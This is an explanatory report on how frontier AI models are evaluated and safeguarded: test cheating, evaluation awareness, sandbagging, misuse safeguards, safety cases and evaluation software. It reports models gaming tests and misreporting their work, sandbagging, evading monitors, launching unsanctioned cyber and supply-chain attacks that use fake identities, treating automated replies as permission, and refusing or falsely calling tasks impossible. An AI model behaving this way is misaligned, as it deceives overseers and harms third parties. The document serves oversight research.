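| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9 to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7 to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6 to 11% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the developer's training methods matter more.

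These figures count attempts to cheat. If every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had succeeded and gone unnoticed, its success rate would have been at most 14 points too high. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no cheating has inflated them, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody has noticed.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes acknowledged an action but called it permitted. Some of these answers may reflect an honest misunderstanding of the rules. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is also unreliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of the cases, and that GPT-5.6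 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, so missing reasoning isn't necessarily concealment. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Cheating doesn't always change a score much. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after a better check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In a version of the test with several copies of the model working together, Anthropic found 11 such answers and ran those questions again with the leaked solutions blocked. The model still got 8 of them right. It is hard to know how to score a run in which a model cheats, because the model might have succeeded without cheating.

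### Three time horizons for one model

METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR (2026) published three estimates of its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
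|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. That estimate is fair only if the four discarded tasks were about as hard as the other six. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, 50 per cent is too high.

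Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If a developer had set a threshold of 16 hours, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule but far above it under either of the other two rules.

METR considers none of these numbers robust, but it used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The conclusion is plausible, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. But METR built the time horizon partly to detect departures from the trend, and here it had to use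 the trend to judge the model.

A model that cheats in a capability test also provides evidence of how it behaves, which the test wasn't designed to measure. After a configuration error made one AISI task impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain.

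### Can models recognise a test?

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions such as lying and sabotage. They built 26 tests and trained OpenAI's o3 model against this behaviour, after which its rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. The model could have become more honest or better at recognising the tests, and probably did some of both. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites earlier work on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Metagaming" is the paper's word for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored.

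*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models recognise tests. It asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that downloadable Chinese models can recognise tests too.

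A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice on their own. This assumes that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the test material. All the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more natural than those written by other models, and effects of this kind were large enough to change the models' ranking.

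The system cards that developers publish with new models report how often the models show awareness of being tested, though the measures differ. Li and colleagues report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training in 2025. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card. By November 2026, Anthropic was counting only cases where awareness appeared to shape one of the model's choices. It found them in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

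At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model often mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Apollo Research reached a similar view of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Transformer.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

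A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 2 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 40 per cent of the time, testers will measure a rate of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 per cent. If it suspects a test 80 per cent of the time, they will measure 3.6 per cent, about a third of the rate in real use.

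Developers have published much more about how often evaluation awareness occurs than about its effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives neither the direction nor the size of this effect. The objection is fair, because evaluators need both to correct a misbehaviour rate using the 43 per cent figure.

Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The largest reported effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a few days' work that its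 author calls very tentative. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the instructions also mentioned that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. If larger studies confirm this, the modest effects in earlier models will be a poor guide to newer ones.

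Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

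The result seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warning did so 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions respected the warning only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated it as the attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that tests always make a model look better than it is.

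### Sandbagging

Models can sandbag. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their general performance. The small model tested in the paper was told to underperform, and did so crudely enough that its answers formed a recognisable pattern. A stronger model may leave no such trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model underperformed without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

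There is much less evidence that ordinary models sandbag without instructions. Some have strategically underperformed in scenarios that researchers designed to give them a reason to. In 2025, AISI searched its past test runs across many models and tasks and found some evaluation awareness and "soft refusals", but no sandbagging. It looked for overt signs, so it could have missed careful sandbagging.

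Developers might also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that superficial unlearning can do this, and that training a model not to refuse may stop open refusals but leave less obvious ones. The second possibility is a problem for evaluators, who use such training to find out what a model can do.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a game to see whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. One team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of staff time to find the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got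 two right, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

Methods that relied on the models' answers did worst. Examining the models' internal activity worked better but raised false alarms. Training on a single correct example from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. This sometimes improved the decoys too, so a jump in score didn't prove sandbagging.

False alarms matter more if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 models sandbags, and a method catches 80 per cent of sandbaggers but also flags 20 per cent of other models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 8 sandbaggers and 198 others, so fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be correct. Asking models about sandbagging can also produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and a smaller one on 6 of 11.

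To measure a model's capabilities, a developer may only need to remove sandbagging, not detect it. The developer can train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and use the higher score, whatever caused the gain. This is harder for long, open-ended tasks because there may be no perfect example to train on. AISI also argues that detection remains important because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

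The game is only a partial guide to real sandbagging. The experimenters directly trained the models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it and their chain of thought did not reveal it. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its chain of thought could show that reasoning. But the training that worked so well in the game might be less effective on such a model.

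### More realistic tests

If models recognise artificial tests, evaluators can try to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI built tests from incidents during internal use of a model that works for long periods, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. This finding is better evidence for the tests than a realistic appearance would be.

A test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if the evaluators started from real conversations. According to Infobae, OpenAI reports that newer models more easily notice invented data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools.

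A model can also learn to recognise a test based on a known failure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI warns in its system card that the result doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its tests.

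### Monitoring runs and real use

Reading the records of test runs is the best available defence against cheating, and both AISI and METR depend on it. Evaluators may not have enough time for this when releases come quickly. Automated monitors help, but people still have to check the doubtful cases.

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought may become less useful. Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade these monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Even so, if Astra's chain of thought shows no misconduct, that is weaker evidence of good conduct than it would be for Sol.

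Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem of models knowing they are being tested, because there is no artificial test to recognise. But it finds problems only once people are using the model, so it can't replace testing for dangerous abilities before release.

Less detected misbehaviour is good news only if the monitoring still works. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models showed far less misconduct, METR might worry more, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. Fable 5.2's results show how hard it is to tell whether a model misbehaves less or is just harder to catch. It cheated on about 10 per cent of runs in peralice's benchmark, against about 30 per cent for the next best model. Peralice at first took some of its flagged runs for grading errors, but looked more closely and found that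 the model had described its solutions inaccurately.

### Examining the model's internals

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it knows it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal activity. In the tests of Mythos Preview, 6.5 per cent of the model's turns showed internal signs of awareness that it didn't mention, and it mentioned being tested in about 1.1 per cent. But an internal signal doesn't prove that awareness affected the result.

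A more informative method is to suppress the signal and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the operator (quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, suppressing the signal removes a protection that the model would have in real use.

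The method also only partly suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but had little effect on awareness the model didn't mention. Outside evaluators often can't use the method because it requires access to the model's internals. A developer with this access could publish the rate of misbehaviour with and without suppression for each important test. A large gap between the two rates would be a reason to distrust the result without suppression, while a small gap would be reassuring only if the developer could show that the suppression had worked.

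## What shows that a model above a threshold can be released?

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, the developer has to judge whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. Developers can't settle this with better capability tests. In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then reduces the risk until it meets them. AI developers mostly lack numerical criteria, so in practice the argument is about whether the safeguards are good enough.

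The more capable the model, the more its release depends on that argument. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested it without the public versions' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave it more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, nobody could plausibly argue that such a model lacks the skill to be dangerous. According to AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a foothold in a real network, and outpace any defenders.

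### Where each safeguard acts

Developers can add safeguards at every point between the training data and the user. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that developers use software to block suspicious queries or return a prepared safe response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet people who want advanced capabilities and monitor account activity.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it can prevent | If someone else has the model's files |
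|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pre-training | The model learning dangerous material | Still works until further training restores the ability |
| Trained refusals | Post-training | The model answering harmful requests | Further training can remove them cheaply |
| Input and output classifiers | Around the model, at each request | Harmful requests and answers getting through | No longer work |
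| Access limits | At the user's account | Unvetted people using the riskiest functions | No longer work |
| Monitoring | Across many requests over time | Misuse that no single request reveals | No longer works |

Most of these safeguards fail if someone steals the model, so security is part of the case for release. For Astra, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of tool-use sessions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

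Several layers of safeguards are better than one, but how much better depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose trained refusals and an output classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. One request in a hundred gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does if both miss the same requests. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as each layer. RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND's list of layers includes some outside the model, such as screening for the materials an attacker would need.

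### How to test a safeguard

In February 2025, AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In May, it published an example safety case for such safeguards to make the test results more useful for decisions.

Testing a safeguard starts with stating what it must prevent. "Blocks harmful biology" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a safeguard has failed. A better requirement might be that a science graduate with no experience of attacking AI systems can't, within a month, get detailed help with any of ten listed laboratory tasks. The attacker and the tasks should come from the threat model. Otherwise red-teamers may spend their time on requests that hardly matter.

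Red-teamers then try to defeat the safeguard, and the developer records how long they take. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In its report on models up to October 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

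This is a big improvement, but several hours is less than a day's work for one expert, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports large differences between systems, which AISI attributes mainly to how much companies invest in their safeguards. If that is right, companies with weak safeguards could improve them considerably by investing more.

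The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are only a rough guide to how long an attacker would need. Most novices would take longer than an expert, or give up. But an expert can publish a jailbreak that novices then copy in minutes, and software can automate the search. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

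A red team can also conclude too early that a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, the testers built an attack that worked about half the time.

The developer must also measure how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks. A filter that refused every biology question would be hard to defeat, but biologists couldn't use the model. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that the information someone would use to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A classifier therefore can't judge a request by its topic alone.

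Blocking even a small share of harmless requests can affect many people. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of malicious requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless for each malicious one. This is a good reason to vet researchers and loosen the filter for them instead of for everyone.

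With these results, the developer can estimate the remaining risk. In the earlier example of ten groups a year, an unprotected model added 0.2 expected successful attacks a year. If only one group in twenty could get past the safeguards, the model would add 0.01, or one attack in a hundred years. But suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works for every group, and the developer takes a month to fix it. That month adds about 0.017 expected attacks, nearly twice as much as the other eleven months together. Fixing jailbreaks quickly can therefore matter more than improving the safeguards further.

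The hardest step is estimating "one group in twenty" from expert hours, because it requires a guess about how skilled and persistent attackers are, which a red team can't measure.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can't repair the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded. Data filtering is attractive for such models because the protection is in the model itself.

Anthropic researchers trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy above random guessing fell by 33 per cent on a test of harmful capabilities, while useful abilities were preserved. On a test where guessing scores 25 per cent, this would be like a fall from 55 to 45 per cent. Filtering reduced the models' harmful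 capabilities but did not eliminate them.

Filtering is also harder to reverse than other safeguards. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) were trained without text on dual-use biology, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, intended to restore that knowledge. This is far more than it takes to undo trained refusals, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that those 10,000 steps would cost an attacker with suitable data less than 100 dollars.

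Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied filtering in protein language models, and AISI published a summary on 26 October 2026. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists can use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release these models for download.

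The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, but the improvement without viral training data was only 36 per cent as large as with it (95 per cent interval 13 to 60). For other proteins, it was 99 per cent as large.

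The effect varied a lot between viruses. Most of the loss was on proteins from retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A developer who reported only the average would therefore give a misleading picture of the protection against any particular virus.

The protection also didn't last, because further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. Even in the most expensive case, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Recovery took roughly three to six times as much computation for the largest model as for the next largest, so cost might become an obstacle for much bigger models.

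The results warrant caution because the researchers trained each model only once, used a single model design, and measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. But the study is good evidence that filtering alone would not stop someone with modest resources and the right data. Maiwald and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well. Restricting access to sensitive data might therefore help, though most of the data relevant to these models is already public.

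### Rebuilding a restricted tool

A developer can also keep a biological tool on its own servers and choose who may use it. This gives less protection if others can build their own version from a published description.

AISI and SecureBio tested this in the second study that AISI summarised on 26 October. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents the training data for a biological tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics chip, without internet access, to build a working version of the tool. The researchers scored each version on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table gives the range of the agents' average scores when they had the full paper.

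| Tool | What the test measured | Code available? | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A molecular design tool, not named | Whether the molecules it proposes are chemically valid | No | 99 to 101% |
| ProteinMPNN | How well it recovers the sequence of a protein from its shape | Yes | 77 to 110% |
| RFdiffusion3 | Whether the protein structures it generates are designable | Yes | 0 to 23%, without GPT-5.6 Sol |

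GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost 100 per cent on RFdiffusion3 by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of building the tool. The researchers concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. An attempt cost 13 to 31 dollars on average, depending on the tool.

The study doesn't show that agents can rebuild dangerous tools that developers keep private. Only one of the three tools had private code, and it was the simplest. A valid molecule may also be useless, so agents that match the tool on validity may not match it overall. The agents may have remembered the public tools from their training. An automated check found at least suggestive signs of this in 24 of 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN.

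The agents did about as well on the closed tool when given only the abstract as when given the whole paper. Withholding the code and even most of the method may therefore offer little protection for simple tools if the training data is available. The researchers supplied that data, so the study, like the one on filtering, suggests that control of data deserves more attention.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that agents could help people modify existing biological tools as well as build new ones. Such help could also weaken data filtering, which now works partly because many people don't know how to retrain a model. Safeguards on the agents may help. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of their study because it refused the task, though four other models did not refuse.

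### When nobody asked for the attack

Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people with bad intentions, but a model can also cause harm while working for an honest user. OpenAI's requirements for Astra's safeguards cover both dangers. Vetting users does little to prevent harm when the user is honest. Classifiers can help in both cases, because a filter that stops attack code can stop it whether the user asked for it or the model wrote it unprompted.

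AISI had already seen the second danger in its own work. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations.

AISI then built a simulation to find out how often models would do something similar. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most runs started from a summary of earlier work, like those models write during long tasks. This let AISI study the later stages of a long cyber task without running all of it. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.

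In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Astra completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

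Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

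Astra completed more than four times as many attacks as Sol. The gap reflects skill as well as willingness to break rules, since Astra is better at cyber attacks and Sol may have started some that it couldn't finish. Completed attacks still matter most to anyone deciding about a release.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol, because OpenAI's tests cover many situations, while AISI concentrated on one in which models had already failed.

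The 29.2 per cent comes from a test without safeguards that AISI thinks would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what the public version of Astra would do. But OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists more of Astra's cyber abilities, presumably with looser filters that would give less protection against an attack nobody requested, even if every specialist is honest. The case for giving the specialists access therefore has to depend more on isolation and monitoring.

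### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its simulation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision followed the poor alignment results described earlier. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links it to a concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

OpenAI's risk tiers could hardly have led to this decision on their own. The new model was presumably in the Critical tier, but so was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. The difference was in how the models behaved.

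When a model misbehaves more often, the other safeguards have more to catch. Suppose a monitor stops 99 per cent of a model's unauthorised actions. If the model attempts 100 such actions in a million tasks, one gets through. If its successor attempts 500, five get through, even though the monitor is just as effective. A developer can therefore reasonably release one model and hold back another that has the same abilities and safeguards but misbehaves more often.

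The decision is good evidence that behaviour tests can stop a release, even after the company has planned a date. It is a less useful guide to future decisions, because OpenAI's tier definitions set no limit on how often a Critical model may exceed its instructions.

### What a safety case adds

A developer may have red-team times, classifier error rates and results from behaviour tests, but it still needs one argument that connects them to a decision about release. This argument, called a safety case, contains a main claim, the narrower claims that support it, the evidence for each and the assumptions behind them.

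The main claim might be that offering a certain model through the developer's own service for a year, with certain safeguards, adds an acceptable amount of risk. It could depend on these five claims:

1. The threat models cover the main ways in which the model could cause severe harm. The evidence is expert review and past incidents.
2. Few attackers would get past the safeguards. The evidence is the time that red-teamers needed.
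3. The developer would notice and repair a failed safeguard within days. The evidence is practice exercises and its record with earlier failures.
4. The model rarely takes harmful actions on its own, and monitoring would stop most of those it does take. The evidence is behaviour tests and attacks on the monitor.
5. Nobody is likely to steal the model. The evidence is security testing.

Laying out the argument this way lets readers see which claim each result bears on. AISI's simulation is evidence against the fourth claim but has little bearing on the second. A developer that has tested its classifiers thoroughly but never practised a repair has a gap in its evidence for the third claim, which would be easy to miss in a long list of scores.

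Doubts about the supporting claims also accumulate. If the main claim needs all five supporting claims, each is 95 per cent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A developer could be satisfied with the evidence for each claim and still have nearly a one in four chance that at least one is false.

### Writing the case after the decision

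A company that has already decided to release a model could write a safety case to justify that decision. The company usually chooses the threat models, the tests and the meaning of "acceptable", and it has customers waiting. If red-teamers break a safeguard in 12 hours, the company can argue that most attackers would have given up after 10. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about developers who look for problems and find none also applies here, because a company can choose where to look.

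Outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence led a company to conclude that a model could be released, or whether the conclusion came first and shaped the evidence. For example, OpenAI announced Astra's tier and safeguards together. It had spent weeks strengthening the safeguards, so they may have been ready by then, but a company that had already settled on a release date could have made the same announcement.

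The objection is a strong reason not to trust a safety case just because it exists, but a weaker reason to go back to a list of test results. A company can select test results just as easily, and readers then have to guess how it got from the results to the decision. A safety case at least gives critics specific claims to dispute.

Developers can reduce the problem by setting the requirements before they see the results, much as researchers register a clinical trial's main outcome in advance. If a company commits in March to hold a model back unless its safeguards withstand 40 hours of expert attack, it will find it much harder to justify releasing the model in September when the safeguards lasted only 12 hours. Developers can also have a separate team write the strongest case against release.

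## What software runs the tests, and how are they kept contained?

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from agent evaluations, in which a model works on a computer for many steps. The software that runs these tests has to supply the computer, pass messages to and from the model, determine when an attempt is over and score the result. It should also keep the model from affecting anything outside the test, which several evaluators failed to do in 2026.

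A common choice is Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in 2024. According to AISI, Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on it. A companion library contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

### One attempt, step by step

An evaluator using Inspect chooses a set of tasks, a model, a solver and a scorer. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and for an agent it includes the scaffold. AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes built-in parts for prompts, tools, long conversations and scoring by another model.

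In October 2025, AISI published a study of hidden-flag tasks that shows how these parts work together:

1. The scaffold sends the model a message explaining its role, then the task.
2. The model replies with commentary and usually a tool call, which is a request to run a tool. Some models also produce hidden reasoning. The tools could run Python code or other commands, take compiled programs apart, and submit a flag.
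3. The sandbox, an isolated Linux machine, carries out the request. The scaffold returns the output to the model along with the earlier messages, but without the earlier hidden reasoning.
4. If the model replies without a tool call, the scaffold automatically tells it to carry on, using its best judgement.
5. The loop repeats until the model submits the right flag, fills its context window (the text it can take in at once) or uses 2.5 million tokens.

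The transcript is the log of all these messages. Minor details of the set-up can matter a lot. For example, the automatic message in step 4 keeps a hesitant model working, but in AISI's later simulation Astra sometimes treated this kind of reply as permission to attack.

### Running thousands of attempts

Inspect needs a lot of other software around it when an organisation runs tests on a large scale. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes this software in five layers:

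- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with containment that depends on how risky the work is.
- Connect manages requests to the companies that provide models, so that the organisation can audit them and control costs.
- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale lets them run the largest downloadable models on supercomputers.

Evaluators usually give every task the same number of attempts, although some success rates take far fewer attempts to measure than others. By the usual approximation, measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 attempts if the rate is 50 per cent, but only about 35 if it is 90 per cent. If the evaluator has planned 100 attempts at each task, nearly two-thirds of those at the 90 per cent task are more than this precision requires.

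AISI's optstop can end such sampling early. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* treats an evaluation as a sequence of measurements that continues only where uncertainty is still high. The program tracks the plausible range for each task and for the whole group of tasks, and stops sampling when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop requires more data, because a single rare success may be what the test was meant to find.

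AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that stopping early saved 57 to 97 per cent of planned attempts without affecting the scores. AISI measured this on public benchmarks such as MATH, where attempts are cheap and evaluators can plan many. A cyber range with ten attempts per model leaves far fewer attempts to save, though each one costs more. A cautious team can first run optstop in "shadow mode", which completes every planned attempt and reports what stopping early would have saved.

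### What 6,390 transcripts showed

The October 2025 study covered nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 tasks 10 times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. AISI then read a sample of failed attempts and searched the rest with software to find out whether the scores reflected what the models could do.

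One model refused to do the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It typically submitted its refusal as if it were a flag, the scaffold marked the flag as wrong, and the model refused again. This often went on for about 800 messages. The model used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

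How much refusals distort a score depends on whether they are spread across attempts or concentrated on particular tasks. Suppose a model refuses a task at random 30 per cent of the time and solves it in half of the remaining attempts. Its success rate per attempt falls from 50 to 35 per cent, but it still has about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it always refuses the task, it scores zero on both measures.

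AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that several other models often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30 per cent of their messages claimed that the task was impossible with the information provided. One model gave up in a long letter that began "My dearest friend". Two models from one developer barely used their hidden reasoning, although AISI had set it to high.

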